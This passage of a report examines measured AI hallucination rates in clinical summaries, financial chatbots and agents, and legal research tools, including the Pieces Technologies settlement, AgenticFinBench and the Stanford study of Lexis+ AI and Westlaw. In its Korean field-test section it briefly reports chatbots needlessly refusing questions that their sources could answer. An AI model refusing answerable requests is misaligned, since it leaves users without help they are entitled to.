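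The physicians' impressions warrant some caution. TechTarget reports that nearly a third of them thought the tool saved more than 15 minutes per summary, but the measured savings were at most 2.9 minutes and not statistically significant. A physician who misjudges time can still be good at spotting a wrong drug, but this result gives little support for treating user surveys as measurements.

### The Pieces Technologies settlement

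Vendors also publish hallucination rates. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarised patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or less than one in 100,000. At least four major Texas hospitals had been using the software. The advertised rate led to legal action, and in September 2024 the Texas Attorney General, Ken Paxton, announced a settlement with the company.

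Paxton's office alleged that the advertised figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. The settlement involved no fine. Pieces agreed that whenever it advertised such a figure, it would either define the measure and explain the calculation or have an independent auditor check the claim. It also agreed to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products. The company denied wrongdoing and said it had represented its hallucination rate accurately.

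The settlement did not establish the true rate, so it doesn't prove that the advertised rate was wrong. The requirement to publish a definition and a method is still useful because "severe" and "one in 100,000" mean little without them. If the rate were per sentence and notes averaged 29 sentences, as in the study by Asgari and colleagues, about one note in 3,500 would contain an error. If "severe" covered only errors likely to kill or disable a patient, the product could record the wrong drug every day and still meet the advertised rate.

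### The studies compared

The results below can't be ranked together because the audits counted different units, defined hallucination differently and used different checkers.

| Study | What it counted | Unit | Who checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor General of Ontario | Fabricated content; wrong drugs counted separately | Vendor, over two notes | Medical evaluators, using simulated recordings | 9 of 20 fabricated content; 12 of 20 recorded a wrong drug |
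| Asgari and colleagues | Anything the transcript doesn't support | Sentence in a note | Two doctors and a senior clinician, using transcripts | 1.47%, of which 44% major |
| Fox and colleagues | Failures that survived an attempt to refute them | Note | AI searches and a panel of AI models, using the source | At least 31.3% |
| Taylor and colleagues | Invented information that nobody discussed | Note | The treating physician, from memory | 11.5% |
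| Harvey and colleagues | Accuracy on a five-point scale | Note | The treating provider | 84.6% rated 4 or 5 |
| Shah and colleagues (ChatEHR) | Claims absent from the record or contradicted by it | Summary | Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the record | 0.73 absent and 1.60 contradicted per summary |
| Stanford University (MedAgentBrief) | Hallucinations as physicians understood the word; inaccuracies counted separately | Summary | Physicians giving feedback | 2% with hallucinations; 20% with inaccuracies |

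## What audits of financial AI systems have found

Most of the measured evidence about financial AI systems comes from two studies, a field test of a live question-answering service in South Korea and a benchmark that ran AI agents on requests from real users. As in healthcare, neither study produced a rate of undetected hallucination, because neither measured what a firm's own checks miss. The accounting firm EY and the US brokerage regulator FINRA have published definitions, limits and advice, but no error rates.

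### A field test of a live Korean service

Cho and colleagues, whose K-FinHallu benchmark tested checkers on planted errors, also report figures from a company that runs a RAG-based financial chatbot. Human assessors read 2,265 of its responses and flagged 960 (42%) as errors. These included hallucinations, mishandled attempts to manipulate the chatbot, answers that needed trimming and answers based on outdated documents. A closer inspection of 434 flagged responses confirmed that 224 (51.6%) were hallucinations.

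If the same share holds for all 960 flagged responses, about 495 of them are hallucinations (960 × 224/434). That is 21.9% of all 2,265 responses, the rate Cho and colleagues report. This estimate assumes that the 434 inspected responses were typical of the 960 and that the 1,305 unflagged responses contained no hallucinations. The table shows how the estimate changes under other assumptions.

| Hallucinations among the 526 uninspected flags | Hallucinations among the 1,305 unflagged responses | Estimated rate |
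|---|---|---|
| 51.6%, as in the inspected flags | None | 21.9% |
| None | None | 9.9% |
| All | None | 33.1% |
| 51.6% | 5% | 24.8% |
| 51.6% | 20% | 33.4% |

Cho and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 434 flags for inspection. If they drew them at random, chance would move the estimate by only about 1.5 percentage points either way. If the inspectors started with the clearest or most serious cases, 51.6% is probably too high for the uninspected flags. Selective inspection could easily move the estimate by several points.

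The assumption that unflagged responses contain no hallucinations is probably wrong, since human reviewers miss errors. If 5% of them did, that would add about 65 hallucinations and raise the estimate to 24.8%. The assessors would then have caught 88% of all hallucinations, far more than the physicians caught in the simulation with planted errors. If the rate were 20%, the assessors would have caught 65%. The company could narrow this range by having experts check a random sample of 300 unflagged responses. If they found no hallucinations, the rule of three would limit the missed ones to about 1% of unflagged responses, which would add at most about 0.6 points to the overall rate.

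#### The kinds of error in live use

Of the 224 confirmed hallucinations, 82 added details or opinions that the retrieved passages didn't contain, and 65 answered questions that the passages didn't cover. Another 45 contradicted the passages or an earlier part of the conversation. Of the rest, 21 were irrelevant answers and 11 were refusals to answer when the passages contained the answer. These 32 don't count under the definition given earlier unless they include an unsupported claim. Excluding all of them lowers the estimate from 21.9% to about 18.8%.

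About two thirds of the confirmed cases therefore involved information that was not in the source, which AI judges accept more readily than a contradiction. Only 22 cases were classed as wrong numbers. A firm that relied on matching figures against documents would catch those and some of the invented details but miss most of the other cases.

Needless refusals made up 5% of the hallucinations in the live service, compared with two thirds of those the same researchers saw in the laboratory. A checker tuned to the laboratory mix would have mainly targeted an error that was rare in the live service.

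Cho and colleagues call the system a deployed service in one place and describe the work as a pilot study in another. They don't name the operator or make clear whether customers or invited testers asked the questions. Testers often try to provoke mistakes, so their questions could produce a higher rate than customers' would. The raw cases remain private because they contain proprietary conversations. The published breakdown gives no severity grades, so we can't tell how many of the 224 could have cost a customer money.

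### A benchmark built from real requests

Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, tested agents on 230 financial questions, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. They selected most of the questions from 14,697 requests users made over 30 days, and 40 from a separate set of 23,731 interaction records. They removed duplicates, questions that depended on earlier conversation, and requests for guaranteed returns. The questions range from whether the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ are two different funds to a full valuation of the food company Haitian Flavouring.

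This makes the questions realistic, but they are not a random sample of what users ask. The benchmark also tested agents rather than auditing any firm's live deployment. A bank therefore can't use the benchmark's rates to determine how often its own assistant hallucinates.

The test covered 18 agent configurations, each combining a model with a harness, the program that gives the model its tools and controls what enters its prompt and trace. The agents produced 4,140 responses containing about 233,000 claims, or about 56 per response. The audit did not count forecasts, opinions or recommendations as claims, though these matter a great deal in financial advice. It would therefore leave out an unsupported forecast such as "the supplier's revenue will grow by 12%".

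#### The two-stage audit

An AI auditor examined each claim in two stages. It first checked whether the agent's trace supported every important part of the claim. Tool results, retrieved text and calculations from retrieved figures counted as support, but the agent's own reasoning did not. It then checked whether the claim was true, searching outside sources where the trace was insufficient or contradictory. The auditor could mark a claim as refuted only if it found evidence for the same period that explicitly conflicted with the claim.

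The two checks give four outcomes.

| Outcome | Supported by the trace | Result of the outside check | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any | Inflation averaged about 3% from 1915 to 1970, as the retrieved notes on a book stated (the book gives about 2.5%) |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Confirmed | The cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that investors demand |
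| Unverified | No | Not settled | Core property assets yield 5% to 5.5% when interest rates are high |
| Hallucinated | No | Refuted | Shares in the toy company Pop Mart had risen 16.6% that year (they had fallen about 17%) |

In the Pop Mart case, the agent retrieved a correct report that the shares were down 18%, then contradicted it. It may have dropped a minus sign. A reviewer who checked only for missing research would not have caught the error.

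#### Why true claims don't count

*AgenticFinBench* counts a claim as a hallucination only if the agent's trace doesn't support it and outside evidence refutes it. The researchers require both because a rule based on the trace alone would flag many true statements. A correct definition of the cost of capital, for example, does readers no harm even if the agent never looked it up. Depending on the configuration, the outside check confirmed between 42.72% and 91.45% of the claims that the trace-only rule would flag, which the researchers call false alarms.

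The definition given earlier counts every ungrounded claim as a hallucination. The hallucination rate would then be 3.5% of claims for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Pi harness and 56% for Claude Opus 5.5 on the DSH harness. The rates for DuMate and Seed-2.1-pro would be 88% and 99%, but the researchers had only partial traces for these two configurations, so some of the claims may have had unrecorded support. Counting an agreed list of background facts as support would lower all these figures. Verified but ungrounded claims averaged 36% on the simpler questions and between 13% and 16% on the harder ones, which suggests that many of them were textbook knowledge.

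Some agents' ungrounded claims are much more likely to be false than others'. Among the ungrounded claims that the auditor could confirm or refute, 0.2% were false for GPT-6 Astra and 29.5% for DeepSeek on Pi. Maynez and colleagues found in 2020 that more than 90% of such additions were wrong, so strong models have improved a great deal. For GPT-6 Astra on public-market questions, leaving out true additions seems reasonable.

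The rule of not counting unverified claims would work less well inside a firm. Anyone can check Pop Mart's share price, but no public source covers a client's portfolio or the terms of a private loan. If an assistant invented a clause in that loan and the auditor couldn't see the contract, the auditor would mark the claim as unverified and not count it. A firm auditing work on private records should count every claim that the records don't support.

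#### Rates per claim and per response

Every configuration hallucinated at least once. The rates run from 0.03% to 2.38% of claims, but from 0.9% to 47.0% of responses.

| Model and harness | Claims per response | Hallucinated claims | Responses with a hallucination | Verified but ungrounded claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex CLI | 32 | 0.03% | 0.9% | 14.78% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex CLI | 46 | 0.09% | 3.0% | 17.20% |
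| Claude Opus 5.5, Pi | 56 | 0.20% | 10.9% | 12.18% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Codex CLI | 70 | 0.26% | 13.0% | 5.33% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Pi | 127 | 0.62% | 41.7% | 1.48% |
| DuMate, DuMate CLI | 39 | 2.38% | 41.7% | 62.03% |
| Seed-2.1-pro, Trae Work | 49 | 2.13% | 47.0% | 70.91% |

DeepSeek on Pi and DuMate hallucinated in the same share of responses, although DuMate's rate per claim was almost four times as high. DeepSeek's answers contained more than three times as many claims, so each had more chances to include an error. A vendor could advertise the 0.62% rate per claim even though two out of five of DeepSeek's answers contained a refuted claim.

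GPT-6 Astra's 0.9% is two responses out of 230, with a 95% interval from zero to 2.2%. Many neighbouring configurations are also too close to rank. When the configurations are ordered by bad responses, only two of the 17 gaps between neighbours were large enough to rule out chance at the 95% level.

Hallucination rates varied widely between harnesses. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash hallucinated in 13.0% of responses on Codex CLI and 41.7% on Pi, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had their lowest rates on Pi. Instructions and tools also differed between these set-ups, so the harness software may not be the whole cause. A firm still can't assume that a model's published rate will hold for its own product, which has different tools and instructions.

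The share of bad responses, averaged over the configurations, rose with question difficulty, from 12.2% on direct lookups to 19.6% on the most complex research tasks, though there were only ten direct lookups. Questions that asked the agent to compare investments had the highest rate of any category, at 22.5%.

#### How errors changed the ranking

Zhou, He and colleagues also scored each answer out of 100 against a checklist written for its question. For a question about Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio, the checklist included defining the ratio correctly and giving a worked example. On the checklist alone, DeepSeek on Pi came first with about 95 points. The researchers then took off points for factual errors, usually 3 for a minor error, 12 for a major one and 25 for one that reversed the main conclusion. These deductions averaged 7.58 points for DeepSeek, which fell to fourth, and 0.27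 for GPT-5.6 Sol on Codex CLI, which rose from fifth to first.

The leading scores are close and their intervals overlap, so the change in ranking matters less than the size of DeepSeek's drop. The checklist mostly rewarded covering the right points. DeepSeek's very long answers probably covered more of them, but they also had more room for factual errors.

Financial experts compared pairs of answers without knowing which model had written them. When the checklist and the audited score ranked a pair differently, the experts preferred the answer with the higher audited score in 66.1% of pairs and the answer with the higher checklist score in 19.9%. A buyer who graded agents only on whether their answers looked complete would often have chosen the answer that experts thought worse.

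#### Agreement with experts

The researchers also checked the AI auditor's labels on a sample of claims. Two of three senior financial experts independently labelled each claim, and the third settled disagreements.

| Question | Claims | Auditor agreed with final expert label | Two experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the trace support the claim? | 2,126 | 92.3% (kappa 0.81) | 93.1% (kappa 0.86) |
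| Is the ungrounded claim true, false or unsettled? | 1,372 | 91.6% (kappa 0.82) | 90.3% (kappa 0.81) |

This agreement is strong, and much better than in the industrial audit by Badave and colleagues, but it doesn't measure the share of hallucinations the auditor catches. Across all configurations, only about 2% of ungrounded claims were hallucinations. If the sample of 1,372 had the same mix, it contained about 30 hallucinations, while the auditor and the experts disagreed about 115 claims. The auditor could have missed a large share of the 30 and still agreed with the experts more than 90% of the time. A separate test on several hundred refuted claims would measure how many the auditor catches.

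A DeepSeek model did the auditing, and four of the 18 configurations also ran on a DeepSeek model. The researchers had a model from another family repeat the checklist scoring and found no measurable bias towards those four. They did not repeat the claim audit this way, but the high hallucination rates recorded for the DeepSeek configurations don't suggest that the auditor was lenient towards them.

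The published rates also leave out claims the auditor couldn't settle. If all of these were false, the share of GPT-6 Astra's responses with a hallucination would rise from 0.9% to 13.5%, and DuMate's from 41.7% to 90.0%. These are upper limits, provided the auditor's other labels are right, and most of the unsettled claims may well be true. Another 231 claims across the benchmark were false but grounded, like the inflation figure copied from the book notes, and belong in the separate tally of source errors.

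### What EY and FINRA have disclosed

In January 2026, EY published *Managing hallucination risk in LLM deployments at the EY organization*, a paper by Shoeibi, DeGange and two other EY AI specialists. It proposes limits on unsupported claims for different kinds of work. Audit tools would have to produce fewer than one per 1,000 outputs, while tax tools could produce up to five and consulting tools up to ten. The paper labels these limits "hypothetical" and gives no measured rate for any EY system.

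By the rule of three, EY would need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no errors to show that an audit tool met its limit. It would need to check about 600 for a tax tool and about 300 for a consulting tool. EY is large enough to do this, at least for its most important tools.

Whether a system meets the limits also depends heavily on what "unsupported" means. In the agent benchmark, GPT-6 Astra made two refuted claims in 230 responses, or about 9 per 1,000 responses, which would meet only the consulting limit. If every claim without support in the trace counted, the rate would be about 5,200 per 1,000 responses. Shoeibi and colleagues describe hallucinations as factually incorrect, fabricated or misleading output, and elsewhere as output that lacks grounding in verified knowledge. Each count could fit one of those descriptions.

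The paper recommends linking every factual claim to an authoritative source and withholding claims that have none. The EY Canada report with the invented McKinsey citation would not have met this standard. The paper itself also contains citation errors. It cites an article about a theorem in mathematical analysis to support a statement about knowledge graphs, and it gives the EU's AI Act the number 2024/1234 instead of 2024/1689. These may be ordinary editing mistakes, but checking each citation against its source would catch errors of this kind.

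Shoeibi and colleagues also propose a regular one- to two-page "Trust report" for each AI system, giving the number of incidents and the system's performance against its targets. Independent assessors would verify it. If EY published these reports with the definition and sample size behind each rate, outsiders would have the live data they now lack.

The *2026 annual regulatory oversight report* (2025) from FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, defines hallucinations as information that is "inaccurate or misleading, yet is presented as factual information". This definition depends on whether the output is true, although FINRA found that firms most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them. For those tasks, a firm already has the source and can check directly whether it supports the output.

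FINRA suggests that firms consider storing prompts and outputs, recording which model version they used, and regularly checking outputs for errors. A firm that did all of this would have most of the records needed for an audit, but FINRA doesn't ask firms to calculate or report an error rate. Its section on generative AI doesn't list failings found at firms, as its section on market manipulation does, and gives no count of hallucinations.

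The same report warns that an agent's many steps can make its results hard to trace. FINRA's annual report had not discussed the risks of agents before, according to a law firm's summary, Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). A year later, FINRA warned that agents can compound hallucinated errors, and suggested keeping detailed logs of their activity and giving them no access to trading or payment systems. *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), which describes these warnings, also reports that a quarter of member firms had told FINRA they used generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

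Those restrictions would limit the damage an agent can do directly, but they wouldn't stop a wrong figure in a summary from reaching an adviser who trades on it.

Of these disclosures, only the Korean field test includes an error rate from a live financial service, and the operator is anonymous. Firms may well measure more than they publish, since a public error rate could alarm clients and help plaintiffs. Without published rates, clients can't compare firms' AI systems, and no one can tell from a regulator's warning about hallucinations whether the problem is getting better or worse.

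### Why the two studies' rates can't be compared

The studies that produced the Korean service's 21.9% and GPT-6 Astra's 0.9% differ too much to show that the service was 24 times worse.

| | Korean field test | Agent benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| System | One live chatbot | 18 agent configurations in a test |
| Material | 2,265 responses | 230 selected questions, answered by every configuration |
| What counts | Contradictions, additions, answers without evidence, irrelevant answers and needless refusals | Claims that the trace doesn't support and outside evidence refutes |
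| True but unsupported claims | Counted | Not counted |
| Unit | Response | Claim, and response with at least one hallucinated claim |
| Who checked | Human assessors and financial experts | An AI auditor, compared with experts on a sample |
| Result | About 21.9% of responses | 0.03%–2.38% of claims; 0.9%–47.0% of responses |

The published breakdowns allow a rough estimate of the Korean service's hallucination rate under the benchmark's definition, which would exclude irrelevant answers and needless refusals and count unsupported additions only if they were false. The rate would be about 4.4% if the 45 contradictions were all false and the 147 additions and answers without evidence were all true, and 18.8% if all 192 were false.

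The benchmark's rates rise under the opposite conversion, which counts a response as bad if any of its claims is missing from the trace. At least 31% of responses would then be bad in every configuration, and GPT-6 Astra's rate would be between 54% and 67%. It would look worse than the Korean service instead of far better, although GPT-6 Astra's answers were long research notes and most of their unsupported claims were true.

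Zhou, He and colleagues released the verdict on each claim, so other researchers can recount the benchmark's hallucinations under a different definition. Only someone with access to the Korean service's private cases could find out how many of its unsupported answers were also false.

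## How measured rates compare with what builders believe

To find out whether a builder has misjudged its system, an auditor needs the builder's written estimate before the audit starts and then an independent measurement of the same version. Both figures have to use the same definition of hallucination and describe the same rate. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers, the flagged rate was 7.6%, the true rate 4% and the undetected rate 1.2%. A builder's estimate of "about 4%" would match the true rate but be about three times the undetected rate. An auditor who had asked only for "your hallucination rate" couldn't judge the estimate, because it wouldn't be clear which rate the builder meant.

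The sample also has to be large enough to test the builder's estimate. In that example, the 95% interval for the undetected rate runs from 0.7% to 2.0%. That result would contradict an estimate of "below 0.1%", but it wouldn't show whether "about 0.8%" was too low.

None of the healthcare and financial audits described above meets these conditions, and there may be no published audit of a deployed enterprise agent that does. Cho and colleagues estimated a rate of 21.9% for the live Korean service but didn't report what its operator had expected. Pieces Technologies advertised a rate for its clinical summaries, but its settlement with Texas produced no independent measurement to compare with it. The remaining evidence, from tests of vendors' marketing claims and surveys, is indirect.

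### Legal research tools sold as nearly free of hallucination

The clearest test of vendors' claims covers LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate US legal research. LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations" for its Lexis+ AI. In February 2024, a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucinations in its Westlaw AI-Assisted Research "to nearly zero". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to both products, to a second Thomson Reuters product called Ask Practical Law AI, and to GPT-4 without retrieval.

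Of the 202 questions, 80 were general research questions, some from bar exam practice. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or the date, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise, including one that asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels. Magesh and colleagues registered the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't later pick the ones that made the products look bad.

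They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. Unlike the definition given earlier, this rule excludes additions that are true but uncited, and includes false statements copied faithfully from an overruled case.

| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average words per answer |
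|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | About 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | About 44% | 350 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | 17%–19% | About half | 175 |

All three hallucinated less often than GPT-4, so retrieval did help. But with about 200 questions, the 95% margin is roughly 5 points either side of 17% and 6.5 points either side of 33%, so even the low end of each range is well above "nearly zero" on questions like these. A fourth labeller independently regraded 48 of the responses and agreed with the original label on 85.4% (kappa 0.77). That much disagreement might shift the rates by several points, but couldn't plausibly remove most of the hallucinations.

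Westlaw's answers were the longest, which gave them more chances to include an error. If Lexis+ AI had written 350 words per answer and made errors independently at the same rate per word, about 26% of its answers would have contained a hallucination. Length could therefore account for roughly half of the gap between the two products. (This is a loose calculation, because the word counts exclude refusals and the rates don't.)

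#### What the vendors meant by hallucination

The LexisNexis claim may have been true in a very narrow sense, since the links did lead to real legal documents. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case in which another judge had written the opinion. They point out that a tool could link every answer to *Brown v. Board of Education* and still meet that narrow standard.

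Thomson Reuters' executives didn't use the word "hallucination" consistently. One seemed to reserve it for invented cases, statutes and regulations, while another applied it to plausible answers that are "completely false". Neither meaning covers an answer that cites a real Supreme Court case for the opposite of what the court decided, as Westlaw's tool did with *Robers v. United States*. A lawyer can catch an invented case by searching for its name, but has to read a real one to discover that the answer misstates the decision.

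A builder who looks only for fabricated sources can miss most hallucinations and sincerely report a very low rate. In the cardiology audit, *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, 10.2% of the 59 distinct hallucinations were fabricated attributions. About two thirds were small departures from a numeric threshold or from the strength or logic of a recommendation.

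#### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not AI-Assisted Research. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was the wrong tool for questions about cases and statutes, according to LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024). The objection was fair regarding the tool's low accuracy, since it searches only practical guides written by the company's lawyers. But the company had turned down several requests for access to AI-Assisted Research, as LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024) reports. When Magesh and colleagues tested that product in May 2024, it gave accurate answers about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, and also hallucinated nearly twice as often.

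Mike Dahn, who ran product management for Westlaw, then said in a statement reprinted by Practice Source that the company's internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on "hundreds of real-world legal research questions". Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had found more errors because it used question types that customers rarely or never ask.

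Thomson Reuters's claim of 90% accuracy is the closest thing to a builder's estimate that can be compared with an independent audit. The comparison is imperfect because the company published the figure after the audit and measured it on different questions. Its statement also doesn't define accuracy. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) compares the 90% with the audit's 42%, but the 42% excludes incomplete answers as well as false ones. If Thomson Reuters counted any answer without an error as accurate, the matching figure from the audit is 67%. The error rates would then be 10% and 33%, which is still a large difference.

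Dahn's explanation can be partly tested by assuming that Westlaw's customers never ask questions with false premises or questions about simple facts, which together made up 52 of the study's 202 questions. The tool hallucinated on about 67 of the 202, so its rate on the other 150 would be 10% only if it had hallucinated on all 52. But accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, so removing those two groups can't explain the gap. Customers' questions could still be easier than the study's within the remaining categories, but only Thomson Reuters has the records to show whether they are.

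Dahn also wrote that customers' feedback was "extraordinarily positive even when they found inaccuracies themselves". Lawyers may well have valued a tool that saved hours despite its mistakes. Their approval is good evidence that they found it useful, but it can't support an accuracy figure.

LexisNexis had less reason to complain, and its *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted Lexis+ AI's lead over Ask Practical Law AI. The two products hallucinated at similar rates, and Lexis+ AI led mostly because Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers more often.

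These rates are for products from spring 2024, and the underlying models have improved a great deal since. LLRX (2026), a legal research site, was still recommending the study to lawyers in April 2026. Anyone buying a tool now would need a new test, ideally with the same 202 questions and a sample of the firm's own questions.

### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys can show whether organisations have any basis for an estimate, but they record what people believe or remember. Most of the recent ones also come from companies that sell related products.

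*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals in ten countries. Splunk, which sells monitoring software, sponsored the survey. Sixty-two percent of respondents frequently relied on agents to work out why their systems had failed, and 56% couldn't measure the quality of the agents' output. Yet 58% said they could reliably catch a model inventing an answer. If everyone answered both questions, at least 14% claimed to catch hallucinations reliably but couldn't measure output quality, so they had no data to support their claim, though it might be true.

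In another survey, VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026), half of 157 organisations said they had, in the past year, released an agent or language-model feature that passed internal tests and then failed in front of a customer. A quarter had done so more than once. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and the most common complaint, from 29%, was that its results matched real-world outcomes poorly. Only about a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

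According to Startup Kit Arabic's *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*, the respondents had chosen to take part and worked at companies with at least 100 employees, so the percentages may not hold for companies in general. The survey also counted organisations with at least one failure of any kind, so a company with one bad answer in a million would count the same as a company with thousands of bad answers. Some failures may have had nothing to do with hallucination. The result is good evidence that passing internal tests doesn't guarantee good performance in use, but it can't be converted into an error rate.

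Later rounds of the survey show that confidence can change quickly. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations* reports that the share of organisations that fully trusted automated evaluation nearly tripled between June and July, while the share reporting a customer-facing failure stayed just under half. The increase came mainly from organisations that reported no such failure. Some of them may have had better systems, but others may have had failures they didn't notice.

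Confidence in automated tests fell in August. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 56% of organisations with autonomous agents let some changes go live on automated tests alone, or planned to within a year, down from 75% in July. Each round surveyed a different self-selected group, so some of the change probably reflects who answered, though Plumb notes that the fall also appeared among respondents with the final say on AI purchases. Among the 140 August respondents, 61% of those who ran tests before release reported a customer-facing failure.

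#### Finance professionals who suspect an error got through

In September 2026, Macabacus, which makes software for financial models and presentations, published a survey of its users. Randall (2026), in *Most finance firms have sent clients an AI-generated error*, reports that 62% of respondents believed an AI-generated error had reached a client or an internal decision-maker in the past year. The other 38% were confident that none had.

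Of the 62%, 46% chose "probably, but no one noticed". Read literally, that is about 29% of all respondents, which leaves 33% who presumably knew of a particular error. If the 46% is instead a share of all respondents, which would also fit the totals, only 16% presumably knew of one. Either way, a large part of the headline figure is suspicion, which is reasonable but which nobody checked against the documents.

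The headlines overstate the survey's findings. Randall's refers to "most finance firms", but the respondents were individuals, several of whom could work at the same firm. Macabacus' *financial services professionals say an AI-generated error has reached a client* (2026) mentions clients but not the internal decision-makers. Macabacus has 75,000 users, but neither account gives the number of respondents, so we can't calculate a margin of error or judge how unusual the respondents were.

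The survey's comparison between junior and senior staff is more informative about belief. Among analysts and associates, who often produce the AI-assisted work, 43% said AI had made them more confident in their models and presentations, compared with 29% of the vice presidents and directors who review it. The reviewers may see errors that their juniors miss, or they may just be more cautious about new tools. A firm could test this by asking both groups to estimate the error rate in the same set of documents, then checking the documents for errors.

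Many organisations have little experience to base an estimate on. In Cleanlab's *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), only 95 of 1,837 respondents had agents in live use, and those teams were still struggling to tell when their agents were right, wrong or uncertain. Adoption has grown since then, but the Splunk survey suggests measurement hasn't kept up.

### How builders come to misjudge a rate

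A builder can get a rate badly wrong without any dishonesty, usually by applying a correct number to something it doesn't describe.

Such numbers often come from test sets. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined systems in which several AI agents discuss a medical case, and counted how often an agent misstated the facts of the case. Across the systems, the rate was 1.5% on MedQA, a set of written exam questions, and 23.9% on VQA-RAD, which asks about radiology images. A builder who tested only on MedQA would have a sound estimate for written questions, but the rate could be about 16 times as high if a hospital used the system on scans.

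Counting complaints gives an even lower rate. In the example of 10,000 answers, 120 hallucinations got past the check. If users noticed a quarter of those and complained about one in ten of the ones they noticed, the builder would receive three complaints. That is a rate of 0.03%, a fortieth of the undetected rate. Making the complaint form harder to find could halve this figure without reducing the number of hallucinations.

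A builder can also mistake a rate per claim for a rate per response. For one DeepSeek configuration in *AgenticFinBench*, that builder would expect a per-response rate of 0.62% instead of 41.7%.

The choice of denominator can even change which model looks best to a builder. *LegalHalluLens* (2026) tested four models on finding and describing clauses in 510 contracts. Among clauses a model correctly detected, Gemini 3 Flash had the lowest rate of content errors, at 50.9%. When the calculation also included clauses the models made up, its rate rose to 65.5%, the highest of the four.

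#### Benchmark scores and harder documents

Builders who haven't measured their own system often borrow a rate from a public leaderboard. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs the best known one, which ranks models by how often their summaries of supplied documents include something the documents don't support. In late 2025, Vectara moved the leaderboard to a harder set of documents. Scores from before and after the change come from different tests, so a higher score afterwards doesn't mean the model got worse. Builders who still quote the old score, though, may expect too few errors on long or technical documents.

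Rates in the table dated 11 May 2026 ranged from 1.8% to 24.2%, according to *AI hallucination statistics*, Elite Content Marketer's compilation of published figures. Even the correct row of the current table may not apply to a product that works from much longer documents, such as the hospital records that Stanford's ChatEHR summarises.

Hallucination rates also depend on the model's tools. The same compilation cites an OpenAI benchmark on which o4-mini had a hallucination rate of 5.1% with web access and 37.7% without it. A bank that used the 5.1% figure to plan a product without web access would underestimate the hallucination rate about sevenfold, if its questions resembled the benchmark's.

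Upgrades can mislead builders too. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 was 11% more accurate than Claude Opus 4.8 but also more prone to hallucinate. This can happen when a model answers questions its predecessor declined and gets some right and some wrong. A builder who reran only the accuracy test after such an upgrade would conclude that hallucinations had become rarer.

### Why incident counts leave out unnoticed errors

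Some organisations judge the risk from records of past failures. *ChatSee warns of AI failures beyond hallucinations* (Tarre, 2026) reports that ChatSee, a company that sells software for tracking AI failures, analysed more than 10,000 enterprise incidents and found that fewer than 10% were related to hallucination. Failures to resolve a request or pass it to a person made up 31.1%. Failures in carrying out actions had risen 62% from ChatSee's baseline in the second quarter of 2024. ChatSee argues that the main sources of failure are changing as companies move from chatbots to agents.

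That may be true of the failures people notice. A customer whose refund never arrives will complain, and the failed payment will appear in a log, but the manager who approved the 12% growth forecast has no reason to report anything.

Suppose a company's agents produce 1,000 hallucinations and 1,000 failed actions in a year, and people notice 5% of the hallucinations and 90% of the failed actions. The incident record will contain 50 hallucinations and 900 failed actions, so hallucinations will make up about 5% of recorded incidents even though they were half of all failures. ChatSee's figure could therefore mean that hallucinations are rare, or that they are common but rarely noticed.

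Classification may lower the share further. If an agent invents an account number and the payment fails, someone might reasonably record the incident as a failed action rather than a hallucination. Even an accurate share of incidents wouldn't show how often outputs contain hallucinations. If 10% of a company's failures are hallucinations, its agents could hallucinate in one answer in a hundred or one in a million, depending on how often they fail.

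Better monitoring can also make a safer organisation look worse. Sinch, a communications company, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% had withdrawn or shut down a customer-facing agent after release, and that the share was 81% among organisations with the most mature governance. Sinch's chief product officer attributes the difference to earlier detection. That is plausible, though the more mature organisations may also have had more agents to withdraw or stricter rules about when to withdraw them. A manager who compared two departments by their number of incidents could reward the one that monitored less.

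### When the measured rate is too high

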